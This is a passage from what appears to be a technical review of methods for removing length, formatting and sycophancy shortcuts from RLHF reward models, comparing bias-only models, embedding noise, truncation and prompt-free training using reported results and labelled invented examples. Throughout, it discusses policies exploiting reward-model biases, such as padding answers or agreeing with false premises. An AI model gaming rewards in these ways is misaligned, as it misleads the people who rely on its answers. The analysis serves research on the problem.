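A little noise added to a text's embeddings hides almost none of the text. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added such noise for a different purpose, to improve chatbots, and set its strength with a parameter α. To check whether the noise changed the text, they added it to 5,200 training examples and replaced each noisy embedding with the nearest real token. Every token stayed the same up to α = 15, and some changed at 25 and above.

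Noise in the harmless range improved the chatbots. With α = 5, a LLaMA-2 model's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 29.8% to 64.7%, as judged by GPT-4. Jain and colleagues suggest that noise keeps a model from overfitting to exact wording, formatting and text length. They studied models that write answers, so this explanation may not apply to reward models. If it does, mild noise would make the bias-only model judge better and rely less on length, which is the opposite of what the developer wants.

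Borrowing their rule for scaling the noise would also be a problem here, because it would leave long answers more readable than short ones. The rule divides the noise by the square root of the number of tokens, so each token in a 400-token text gets half as much noise as each token in a 100-token text. Shen and colleagues' formula has no such scaling.

The type of noise seems to matter less than the amount. Jain and colleagues got similar win rates from uniform and Gaussian noise. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) tested four types of noise on learned embeddings from which a model can reconstruct a whole text. Reconstruction got worse as the noise grew relative to the embedding, with similar trends for all four types.

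At moderate noise levels, whether a feature remains detectable depends on how many tokens carry it. Suppose each relevant token shows the feature with a strength of 1, and the noise adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 to each token.

| Feature | Tokens that carry it | Total signal | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single "not" | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Markers around four bold phrases | 8 | 8 | 14 |
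| A formal tone throughout | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The signals add up in proportion to the number of tokens, but independent errors partly cancel, so the total error grows only with the square root of that number. This is a simplification, since a real network has to learn which tokens to use. It suggests that as noise increases, single facts and negations disappear first, then sparse formatting, then tone and topic, while length remains detectable.

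That order has little to do with whether a feature is a shortcut. Shen and colleagues trained on Helpful and Harmless (HH), an Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two replies by an assistant. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a linear model that predicts the HH choices from 50 features described in words. The largest positive weights were on "includes educational content" and "is structured with clear, distinct sections". Movva and colleagues, in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that HH annotators disliked informality and jokes. A bias-only model under moderate noise could probably learn all of these preferences from HH. The preference for clear sections may be partly a formatting shortcut. But educational content often makes an answer better, and the main model would lose some of its preference for it.

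### Training reward models beside a noisy network

Shen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA or BLOOMZ model, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, as their main model. Their bias-only model was a 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ with a higher learning rate (8e-6 rather than 5e-6). They expected a small, fast-learning network to pick up simple patterns, and added noise to its inputs to push it further towards length. They trained the two models jointly, then used only the main model's score for PPO.

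The table gives their results on HH. The correlations are rank correlations between an answer's score and its length. The answer lengths are averages in characters. (Shen and colleagues don't name the unit, but they capped answers at 512 tokens, and a sample answer that they list as 294 long has exactly 294 characters.)

| Starting model | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, debiased | Length before PPO | Length after, ordinary | Length after, debiased |
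|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.24 | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 0.26 | 0.24 | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.14 | 513 | 689 | 586 |

The correlation fell substantially only for BLOOMZ. For LLaMA it barely changed, although another measure, the Pearson correlation, fell from 0.28 to 0.22. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

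Debiasing affected policy training most clearly for Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. Ordinary PPO lengthened Alpaca's average answer by 176 characters, and debiased PPO lengthened it by 73. On rm-static, a second collection drawn from HH, the increases were 189 and 85. BLOOMZ had the strongest correlation between score and length, yet its answers hardly grew under either reward model, while Alpaca had the weakest correlation and its answers grew most. The correlation is evidently a poor predictor of how much a policy will lengthen its answers.

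Human annotators preferred the debiased Alpaca policy to the ordinary one 57.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The figure was 59.6% with GPT-4 as the judge and 61.4% with AlpacaFarm, an automated evaluation platform. The researchers say only that their human sample was limited. With 100 comparisons, for example, the margin of error on 57.5% would be about ten points either way.

The debiased policy did less well against Alpaca, the model it started from, winning 54.2% of human comparisons. Taken at face value, this means ordinary PPO had made Alpaca's answers worse. A published example shows how that can happen. In response to a violent prompt, the ordinary policy objected and then wrote both sides of an invented conversation, using 962 characters in all, while the debiased policy refused in 294 characters.

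Scores from a separate reward model built on GPT-J conflicted with the human preferences. On average, it scored the ordinary policy higher than the debiased one in all six comparisons, across three starting models and two datasets, though two of the gaps on rm-static were only 0.002. It also scored the ordinary Alpaca policy higher than Alpaca before PPO, 0.241 against 0.191. The GPT-J model may have a length bias of its own, and the human preferences are more direct evidence of quality. Still, Shen and colleagues' claim that their method produces shorter answers with higher rewards holds for only some of the reward models they used for evaluation. Even their debiased LLaMA reward model scored the debiased policy higher in only three of the six comparisons.

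The penalty for drifting away from the starting model helped control length. When Shen and colleagues removed it from PPO on a summarisation task, the average summary grew from 51 to 220 in their length measure. GPT-4 preferred the summaries from the model trained with the penalty 58% of the time.

### Whether the noisy network learned only length

Shen and colleagues infer from the spread of the bias-only model's scores that it relied mainly on length. Its accuracy on preference pairs makes this doubtful. In an experiment with BLOOMZ, it chose the preferred answer about 66.7% of the time, nearly as often as an ordinary reward model (66.9%).

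Length alone does much worse on HH. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), a study of poisoned preference data, reports that picking the longer reply is right for 58.9% of 2,354 clean HH test pairs. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that the preferred text in HH is only 16 characters longer on average. If the same baseline held on Shen and colleagues' test set, length would explain about half of the bias-only model's lead over chance. The rest would have to come from tone, topic or real judgement.

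It is hard to tell what the noise contributed. These are the accuracies from the experiment meant to separate the components, labeled with Shen and colleagues' column headings.

| Model | Vanilla | w/o PoE | w/o Input Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 66.94% | 67.11% | 67.53% |
| Bias-only model | – | 66.73% | 66.58% |

The "w/o" in the labels probably means "with" rather than the usual "without", because training without a product of experts (PoE) would leave no bias-only model to test, and according to the caption, both components improve accuracy. If it does mean "with", adding noise raised the main model's accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered the bias-only model's by 0.15. Noise strong enough to destroy the meaning of an answer should have lowered the bias-only model's accuracy far more. If "w/o" means "without", the main model did best without noise.

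Shen and colleagues don't report the standard deviation of their noise. Without it, another developer can't tell whether the noise left every word readable or hid everything except length, and can't repeat the experiment exactly.

Their test of model size adds to the puzzle.

| Size in the test | Bias-only model | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
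| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

Shen and colleagues don't say whether the main model stayed at 7 billion parameters or changed size along with the bias-only model. If it stayed at 7 billion, the 560-million-parameter bias-only model, the size they used for policy training, cut the main model's accuracy to 57.1%, about ten points below an ordinary reward model, which would be severe over-stripping. If both models changed size together, a network given noisy inputs came within a point of one given clean inputs at every size, so the noise can't have hidden much of the input.

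The bias-only model improved by ten points as it grew. Counting tokens doesn't require 7 billion parameters, so the larger networks must have learned something besides length despite the noise. The smallest may have learned little beyond length, since its 56.4% is slightly below the longer-reply baseline. The component test's results closely resemble the last row of the size test, so the 66.7% may come from a bias-only model much larger than the one in the main experiments.

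Two models trained in a product can both be about as accurate as an ordinary reward model, because joint training allows them to learn the same features and split the weight on each. If the bias-only model were frozen and that accurate, subtracting it would leave the main model with little to learn. In the simplified case from earlier, where each model's share depends on its learning rate, the main model would take 38% of the weight on every feature, including quality and length. It would then rank answers exactly as an ordinary reward model does, with the same relative preference for length. PPO wouldn't reveal the smaller scale of its rewards either, because Shen and colleagues rescale the rewards before using them. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the method has separated length from quality. The smaller correlations and shorter answers are better evidence that it separated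 them to some degree.

The most favourable evidence about the bias-only model comes from a policy that Shen and colleagues trained on its score alone. On HH, that policy's answers averaged 684 characters, almost as long as with the ordinary reward model. GPT-J scored them at 0.148, below the 0.191 for Alpaca before PPO. On rm-static, the score fell from 0.193 to 0.152. Maximising the bias-only score therefore made answers longer and, by GPT-J's scores, worse, as one would expect if the model had mostly learned a shortcut.

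Splitting the test pairs by length, as Zhao and colleagues did, would have tested this more directly. A bias-only model that always favours the longer answer would score 100% on pairs where the longer answer won and 0% on pairs where the shorter one did. Any correct predictions in the second group would have to come from something other than length, but Shen and colleagues don't report accuracy for that group. They also combined a small network, a higher learning rate and noise, so even a clear success wouldn't have shown that noise was the cause. Showing that would take runs at different noise levels with the other two settings fixed.

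### The reverse approach: keep the meaning and change the surface

Noise is meant to remove the meaning and keep the surface. *DynaCF*, the reweighting method that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, does the reverse. Simple rules strip headings, bold text and bullets from the preferred answer, shorten it if it is much longer than its rival, delete repeated sentences, and replace flattering or overconfident phrases with neutral ones. The prompt and the rejected answer stay as they were. The reward model in training then scores the edited answers, and its sensitivity s to the edits determines how much the original pair counts:

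s = average change in the score gap + μ · (share of edits that reverse the preference)

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s).

The parameter μ sets the size of the penalty for a reversal. Suppose the preferred answer leads by 1.2, and removing the bold text cuts that lead to 0.5. If that is the only edit, s is 0.7 and the pair gets a weight of 0.3 in the ordinary loss. If the lead had stayed at 1.2, the pair would have kept its full weight. This method uses no bias-only model, so it has no bias score to subtract.

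The bold text pair shows how this differs from a product of experts. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer the bold answer. Removing its bold text makes the two answers identical, so the whole gap D disappears and s = D. When the bold answer wins, the pair's weight is 1 − D. When the plain answer wins, there is no bold text to remove, and the weight stays at 1. Training settles where the two groups push equally hard:

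0.6 · (1 − D) · (1 − σ(D)) = 0.4 · σ(D).

The solution is D ≈ 0.19, compared with 0.4 in ordinary training, so the method removes about half of the shortcut in this example. Because the weights return to 1 as D approaches zero, the method can't turn the preference for bold text into a penalty, as an overconfident bias-only model can.

Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and tested them on RM-Bench.

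| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| 4 billion, *DynaCF* | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| 8 billion, ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| 8 billion, *DynaCF* | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

Accuracy improved most in the hard condition, where style points to the wrong answer, and hardly changed in the easy one. It also rose in the normal condition, where both answers have the same style. This suggests that the method was not discarding quality signals along with style, which should have lowered accuracy there. The gains were smaller elsewhere, particularly for the larger model, whose overall score on RewardBench 2 went from 67.9% to 68.0%.

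The sensitivity scores improved on ordinary training only when they were updated regularly. When Liu and colleagues computed them once, before training, the 4-billion model reached 38.5% in the hard condition, below ordinary training. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%. A reward model that hasn't yet learned the preferences hasn't learned the shortcuts in them, so scores computed early identify the wrong pairs. This isn't evidence against frozen bias-only models, because they have already trained on the labels.

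*DynaCF* adds about 12% overhead to training, mostly from scoring the edited answers. Treating those answers as extra training pairs made the results slightly worse, so Liu and colleagues use them only to measure sensitivity.

Like a formula, the method requires someone to name the surface features in advance. Its edits also sometimes remove useful information along with padding, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For ordinary chat, an edited answer counts as valid if its tokens overlap with the original's by at least 55%, so an edit could delete a necessary step. The reward model would be right to score that answer lower, but the method would still give the pair less weight. Liu and colleagues edit only the preferred answer. They also didn't train policies on the resulting scores, so the effect on what a language model writes is unknown.

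### The test pairs under light and heavy noise

Results for the five test pairs depend heavily on the noise level. The table uses invented figures for a fairly capable small network, which can read nearly everything under light noise but only length under heavy noise, at 0.5 for every 100 tokens. The full log-odds are the same as before, and the main model's gap is calculated assuming exact subtraction, as with a frozen bias-only model.

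| Pair | Full log-odds | Db, light noise | Main model's gap | Db, heavy noise | Main model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bold text | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Missing step | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| One sentence | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 2.2 |
| Agreement | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Adding light noise to the bias-only model's input gives roughly the same results as using a capable network with clean input. The main model loses the shortcuts in the padding and bold text pairs and most of the shortcut in the agreement pair, but it also loses about two-thirds of its preference for complete instructions.

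Under heavy noise, the network in effect measures only length. It removes the padding shortcut and leaves the missing-step signal nearly intact, as the length and formatting formula did. It does worse than that formula on the bold text pair, because the markers add only a few tokens and the noise hides what they are. A developer could get the same result with less compute by using a token count with a weight that anyone can inspect.

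Only moderate noise could offer something new. The network might detect bold text weakly, which would remove part of that shortcut, and it might detect a gushing or deferential tone that runs through a whole answer. But the agreement pair has no such tone, and the difference between its answers depends on a few words that even moderate noise would hide. Raising the noise enough to protect the missing-step signal would therefore leave the agreement shortcut in the main model. *DynaCF* would miss it too, because the answer that accepts the false premise has no flattery, formatting or extra length for its rules to remove.

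## Bias-only models fed truncated answers or no prompt

Adding noise to the embeddings blurs the whole input. A developer can instead delete part of the text and leave the rest intact, so anyone can read exactly what the bias-only model receives. What the model can learn depends on which part is deleted.

If the developer keeps only the first 40% of each answer, answers of 300 and 200 tokens become 120 and 80. The difference shrinks from 100 tokens to 40, but the bias-only model can make up for this by giving each remaining token 2.5 times the weight, so truncation hides none of the length shortcut. The opening words and any formatting near the top also remain, because truncation removes only the later content.

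Keeping only the first 50 tokens of every answer removes most of the length information. Answers of 200 and 400 tokens are both cut to 50, so the bias-only model can't use length to distinguish them, and the main model learns the preference for length. A little length information remains when an answer is shorter than 50 tokens, or when its opening introduces a list of ten items.

A bias-only model that isn't given the prompt still sees the whole answer, including its length, formatting, tone and factual claims. It can often infer much of the prompt too, since "The capital of Australia is Canberra" answers only one obvious question. But removing the prompt does make it harder for the model to learn when labellers prefer thorough answers and when they prefer brief ones. Learning this was the danger in the earlier example with two kinds of prompt.

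### A premise borrowed from language inference

These methods all rely on the assumption that anything a model can predict from part of the input is a shortcut. That is true almost by definition in natural language inference, because the label depends on both sentences. It need not be true for preference pairs, since one answer's first paragraph can be better than another's, and a page of garbled text is clearly bad even without the prompt.

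Even in language inference, a partial-input model's low accuracy doesn't mean that the data are free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) adds a code letter to each premise and each hypothesis so that the two letters together give away the label. A with B means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, A with F means a contradiction, and A with D means neither. Each letter alone fits all three labels equally well, so a model can't use the code unless it reads both sentences, in which case the label is easy to predict.

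Feng and colleagues also found a natural example in SNLI. A hypothesis-only model labelled 70.1% of the test set correctly. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised accuracy to 74.6% and so solved about 15% of the examples the first model had got wrong. In one of these, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis said that a young boy was crying. The most similar training examples were about children smiling at cameras, so the model could answer "contradiction" without the rest of the premise.

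A reward model could learn the same type of shortcut. Suppose labellers favour answers with code blocks whenever the prompt mentions Python, even if the question is about the language's history, and dislike code blocks everywhere else. If the two habits balance out, a bias-only model without the prompt can't use code blocks to predict the labellers' preferences, so the main model keeps the whole shortcut.

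A partial-input model's high accuracy can also mislead, because a model trained on full inputs may still use the context. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a partial-input or bag-of-words model had labelled correctly. They edited the context by hand so that the right label changed, but left the sentence containing the giveaway cues as it was. A model that relied on those cues would have kept its old answer. RoBERTa, a pretrained network trained on the ordinary data, switched to the new label at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of edit. The exception was a change from "neither" to "follows", where it switched 42% of the time.

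So a model can have a shortcut available and mostly not use it. A product of experts still gives less weight to examples the shortcut can solve, and Amirkhani and Pilehvar objected to this waste of training data.

The April 2026 study *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* uses a classic partial-input model. Its bias-only model, ELECTRA-small (a pretrained network with 14 million parameters), reads only the hypothesis, while the main model is the same network reading both the premise and the hypothesis. Debiasing lowered accuracy on SNLI only from 89.3% to 89.1% and reduced the main model's agreement with the bias-only model from 49.85% to 45.0%.

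The training method divides each example's loss by the bias-only model's confidence raised to the power 1.5, where confidence is the highest probability the model gives to any label, correct or not. Despite the title, this isn't a product of experts, because the method never adds the two models' scores. Examples on which the bias-only model is confidently wrong lose weight, whereas in a product of experts they affect the main model's training most.

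The paper also gives two figures for the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results. Only the lower figure fits the reported 45.0% agreement between the two models, because models with accuracies of 89.1% and 57.7% must both be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of examples. At 45.8%, the bias-only model is far weaker than Gururangan and colleagues' simple classifier, which reached 67%. The small loss of accuracy is believable for a mild reweighting with a weak model, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy would be lost with subtraction.

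### Reward models trained on the start of each answer

The best evidence on truncation for reward models comes from *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), though the study was designed to find out how much of each answer a reward model needs. The researchers kept only the first part of both answers in every pair and trained a reward model built on Gemma 2B with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They tested it on RewardBench. Three of their datasets contain answers written mostly by language models. They added a fourth, SHP, which has answers written by people, to check that their results weren't specific to machine-written text.

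| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP (human-written) | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Discarding half of each answer barely reduced overall accuracy on any dataset, and on RLHFlow it raised accuracy by six points. Changes within individual categories were larger. With 40% of each Skywork answer, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on ordinary chat and rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on reasoning. On RLHFlow, halving the answers raised reasoning accuracy from 59.8% to 83.7%, while the other categories moved by less than three points. The later text may have taught the model something that hurt its accuracy, or results may vary a lot between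 single training runs. The results have no margins of error.

Safety was the most stable category on Skywork. It fell only from 82.2% to 80.3% when the model was given just a quarter of each answer, presumably because a refusal usually comes in the first sentence.

These models were still tested on full benchmark answers, whereas a truncated bias-only model would get only the openings. A separate experiment on UltraFeedback is closer to that situation because the researchers apparently cut the test answers too. Average accuracy over four tasks was 88% with full answers, 87% with the first 40% of each answer, 79.5% with the first 20%, and 70.5% with the first 10%. At 10%, accuracy ranged from 64% for truthfulness to 76% for honesty.

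Training a policy directly on truncated pairs gave a similar result. A Llama 3.1 model had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% before DPO, 24.9% after DPO on full answers and 25.2% after DPO on half answers. DPO on a quarter of each answer gave no gain. Qi and colleagues also compared another DPO-trained model with its starting model, token by token, and found that the two differed most at the beginning of an answer. Using the trained model for the opening and the starting model for the rest earned more reward for a given amount of drift than blending the two models throughout.

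The paper warns that training on only the openings of answers produces "shallow alignment", which can raise scores on metrics while moving a model further from what people want. It doesn't recommend truncation as a way to improve alignment. It also acknowledges that its results may have other explanations, such as limits of DPO.

### Are good openings a sign of quality?

The results allow two readings, and they have opposite consequences for a truncated bias-only model.

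An answer's opening may reflect its real quality. Qi and colleagues use the example of asking whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. One answer begins by saying 9.9 is bigger, the other begins by saying 9.11 is, and the rest of each answer defends its first sentence. A network that reads only the openings can learn to prefer the correct answer. If that network serves as the bias-only model, the main model loses much of that preference, and a policy trained on the main model's score has little incentive to begin with the right answer.

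Alternatively, the preferred answers in both the training data and the benchmark may share superficial early cues, such as a friendly first line, a heading, or the habits of a particular language model. Removing the reward model's reliance on those cues would improve it but lower its RewardBench score, so a developer who chose among bias-only models by that score would reject the one that worked.

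The SHP result is evidence against the idea that the effect comes only from recognising language models' habits, because people wrote those answers. It doesn't rule out length as a cause, because every reward model in these experiments was trained on a fixed share of each answer, which preserves relative length. Qi and colleagues also cut SHP answers to fixed numbers of tokens, but only to test how well a DPO-trained policy's probabilities predicted the human choice. They didn't train reward models on those shortened answers, so the contribution of length remains unknown.

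Two kinds of test pair would help to distinguish these interpretations. In the first, the answers would have equally polished openings, but only one opening would be correct. A truncated model that did well on these pairs would be detecting quality. In the second, the answers would share an opening and differ in quality later on, which would show whether the main model's score still depended on the rest of the answer.

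On either reading, the first 40% of an answer is too much to give a bias-only model. It leads to nearly the same judgements as the whole answer, so subtracting a well-fitted model of it would leave the main model with little preference to learn, valid or not. A much shorter excerpt would be safer, but even a tenth of the answer was enough for 70% accuracy on UltraFeedback, and nobody knows how much of that came from shortcuts.

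### How much reward models depend on the prompt

Bradley-Terry training doesn't force a reward model to use the prompt. The same two answers are rarely paired more than once in a dataset, so a network can lower the loss by learning which answers look good in general. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They used QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model with strong benchmark results, to compute score gaps for answer pairs from two of its training datasets. They then recomputed the gaps after replacing each prompt with random prompts from the same dataset. The new gaps clustered around the original ones, so the model's preference between two answers depended mostly on the answers.

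The test is suggestive but not conclusive. With a random prompt, both answers are usually off topic, so there is no obviously correct gap between their scores, and it may be reasonable for a reward model to still score the clearer one higher. Srikanth and Rudinger's method of editing the context until the right label changes would be a stricter test.

Mao and colleagues then split each score gap into a prompt-free part, which stays the same whatever the prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is the remainder:

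Δr(x, y₁, y₂) = Δr_related(x, y₁, y₂) + Δr_free(y₁, y₂).

Many splits satisfy this equation, so they add a condition. Averaged over the prompts that could have produced these two answers, the prompt-related part must favour each answer half the time:

average over x of σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr_free(y₁, y₂)) = 1/2.

They average probabilities because a few extreme scores can dominate an average of raw scores. For example, an answer that scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and zero on the rest averages 1,000. It beats an answer that scores 1 on the other 99.9% of prompts, even though the second answer is better on nearly every prompt.

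The left side of the condition falls steadily as Δr_free rises, so a binary search can find the solution without training another network. Suppose the score gap is 3, 1 and −1 on three equally likely prompts, and the search starts with the range −4 to 4. The midpoint, 0, gives an average of 0.65, which is too high, so the answer lies between 0 and 4. The new midpoint, 2, gives 0.35, which is too low. The next midpoint, 1, gives exactly 0.5. The prompt-free gap is therefore 1, and the prompt-related gaps are 2, 0 and −2.

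The result depends on how much weight the real prompt gets. For most datasets, nobody can compute how likely each prompt was to produce the two answers, so Mao and colleagues give the real prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. If the real prompt had all the weight, the entire gap would count as prompt-free.

### Postponing pairs instead of subtracting

A bias-only model that never reads the prompt would tend to learn something close to the prompt-free part of the reward, and a product of experts would subtract it. Mao and colleagues split the reward into a prompt-free and a prompt-related part, but they say they cannot use the prompt-related part as a score because the split is inaccurate. It assumes that the two parts add up to the full reward, which may not be true of a real reward model.

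One method uses the prompt-free gap, which is positive when it favours the preferred answer, only to decide the order of training. At each step, it computes the gap for a sample of pairs and trains on those below a threshold. For pairs above the threshold, the model already prefers the right answer for reasons unrelated to the prompt, so they return to the pool and can be sampled again a limited number of times. The threshold comes from sorting recent gaps into a low and a high cluster, and it moves slowly as training proceeds. As in a product of experts, the model learns less from pairs that a simpler judgement already explains, but the final score doesn't have to cancel out that judgement.

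One test of the method on a known shortcut used a version of SHP in which the preferred answer was longer in 80% of pairs. A small Llama model trained in the ordinary way averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, and one trained with reordering averaged 55.8%. Another test added copies of part of the data, with the preference reversed in each copy and a sentence added to the prompt to justify the reversal, such as a request for the shortest possible response. The model trained in the ordinary way averaged 46.4% and came to favour the originally rejected answers. The model trained with reordering averaged 51.6%, close to the 52.0% of a model that had never seen the altered copies.

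The gains also appeared on unaltered data. Reordering 300,000 pairs from the RLHFlow collection raised the RewardBench average from 72% to 82% for a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral 7B. The Llama model's safety score rose from 67% to 81% and its reasoning score from 78% to 89%. When the researchers used a reward model trained on SHP to choose pairs for DPO, the policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 30.5% to 40.6%.

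These results support the view that ordinary reward models neglect the prompt. They don't show that a developer could safely remove everything a prompt-free model learns, because reordering lets the reward model keep it.

### Quality signals that need no prompt

A reader can judge much of an answer's quality without the prompt. They can tell whether the answer is coherent and grammatical, contradicts itself, gets its arithmetic right, or breaks off mid-sentence. They can also spot a false statement about the world, an insult, or instructions for making a weapon. A bias-only network that reads whole answers could learn any of these signals if the training pairs differed in them, and the main model would then lose them.

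Harmlessness is the most worrying case because the danger is in the reply itself. If subtraction left the main model with a reward gap of only 0.3 between a safe reply and a dangerous one, any other feature that adds more than 0.3 could outweigh safety during policy training.

Other signals depend on the prompt, such as relevance, adherence to a requested format, and whether the answer fits the numbers in the question. The main model would keep most of its preference for these. It would become good at checking whether an answer responds to the prompt but poor at judging the answer's quality.

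### Training that rewards use of the prompt

Two other methods try to make the reward model attend to the prompt without building a prompt-free bias-only model. In the Google DeepMind paper *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) distinguish a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and the answers, from artifacts, which depend on the answers alone. They prove that ordinary training can't always identify which of the two caused the labels. For example, if longer answers were always better by a fixed amount, a preference for length and a preference for quality would fit the data equally well.

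One remedy is to swap answers between prompts. An answer written for the prompt beats one borrowed from another prompt, and two borrowed answers tie. A borrowed answer with bold text therefore loses to a plain answer that is on topic and ties with a plain borrowed answer, so bold text alone doesn't improve its ranking. With this method, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, and the length-controlled win rate of a policy trained with DPO rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

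The swaps don't strictly rule out a shortcut, though, because a flexible network could learn to reward length only when an answer is on topic. That rule would fit the original labels, the wins over borrowed answers and the ties.

The ties could also cause over-stripping. Two borrowed answers tie even if one is coherent and the other isn't, or one is harmless and the other dangerous, so the model learns to ignore those differences when the answers are off topic. Other researchers' replications give conflicting evidence on whether this does damage. Mao and colleagues found that swapping raised safety accuracy from 67% to 75% for their Llama model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that it lowered safety from 89.7% to 81.0% for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and from 83.2% to 68.9% for a smaller one. They had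 to adapt the method's handling of ties to Bradley-Terry training, which may explain part of the drop.

Lu and colleagues published their own method in April 2026. It favours answers from which a program can recover the prompt. They collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models. They turned each answer into a sparse list of features and trained a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding from those features. The four answers to a prompt share its subject but vary in style, so the decoder predicts best when it relies on the subject and ignores the style. Its squared error, s, is low when an answer closely reflects the prompt.

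In a test on 300 pairs, the decoder gave the original answer a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It gave the preferred answer a lower error than the rejected one 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. The error therefore measures something other than human preference, which a reward model still has to learn from the labels.

During reward-model training, the error enters the loss as

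−log σ(Dm + k · (s_preferred − s_rejected)),

where k sets the strength. This is the product-of-experts loss with Db equal to k times the difference in error. But the added score isn't a model of any shortcut. It gives a lead to the answer that reflects the prompt less well, which the labels don't support, so the main model has to cancel it by learning the opposite preference. The trained score is the ordinary score minus k · s. In the worked example with length, the same cancellation produced an unwanted penalty of 0.6 per unit. Here it produces a bonus for staying on topic, and the developer wants that bonus.

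The decoder method raised the 9-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, with most of the gain in reasoning and difficult chat pairs. Swapping answers reached 85.9% in the same comparison and did better than the decoder method on the 2-billion-parameter model. When the 9-billion-parameter model chose the best of eight answers, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%.

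Safety accuracy fell by 1.5 points for the larger model and four points for the smaller one. A refusal contains less information about a harmful request than a dangerous answer does, so its error is higher. Lu and colleagues switch off the added term when the preferred answer's error exceeds the rejected answer's by more than a threshold, which affected about 7% of training pairs. They also acknowledge that a false answer can have a low error if it is on topic.

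### The test pairs with part of the text missing

None of these studies uses a truncated or prompt-free reward model in a product of experts, so the table again uses invented figures and exact subtraction. It compares three fairly capable networks. One gets the prompt and the first 40% of each answer, another gets the prompt and the first 50 tokens of each answer, and the third gets whole answers without the prompt. The missing installation step is assumed to come late in the instructions.

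| Pair | Full log-odds | Db, first 40% | Main model's gap | Db, first 50 tokens | Main model's gap | Db, no prompt | Main model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bold text | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Missing step | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| One sentence | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 2.4 |
| Agreement | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

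The 50-token cut works well on the padding pair only because the plain answer ends before the cut. If the same 80 tokens of padding came at the end of a 200-token answer, Db would be zero and the main model would learn the whole shortcut. The result for bold text also depends on how many of the four phrases come before the cut.

Truncation preserves the missing-step signal because the missing step comes late. If it were the first step, both truncated networks could detect the gap, and the main model might keep only 0.7 of the 2.0. A policy trained on such scores would have a stronger incentive to complete the end of a set of instructions than the beginning. The network without the prompt can detect a gap anywhere, since the instructions themselves show that they are about a router.

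The one-sentence pair reverses the comparison. The network without the prompt lacks the instruction to write one sentence, so it scores the longer summary with bold phrases higher. As with the length and formatting formula, the main model then learns an exaggerated preference for the one-sentence answer. The truncated networks receive both the instruction and the start of a second sentence, so they remove part of the main model's training signal for following the instruction.

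Networks fed truncated answers remove most of the agreement shortcut because an answer usually accepts or rejects the user's claim in its first sentence. They would also remove part of the preference for agreeing with a user who is right, as would a capable network fed the full text. The benefit depends on how early the correction appears. If the correct answer began with a paragraph about the history of the Great Wall before explaining that nobody can see it from the Moon, the correction would fall outside the 50-token network's input, and the main model would learn the shortcut in full.

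## What direct comparisons and policy training show

No published experiment appears to have varied only the bias-only model while keeping the data, the main model and the removal method fixed. The two closest papers each compared several debiasing methods on the same data, but the methods differ in more than their bias-only models, so the rankings apply to whole methods.

### Length debiasing on one dataset

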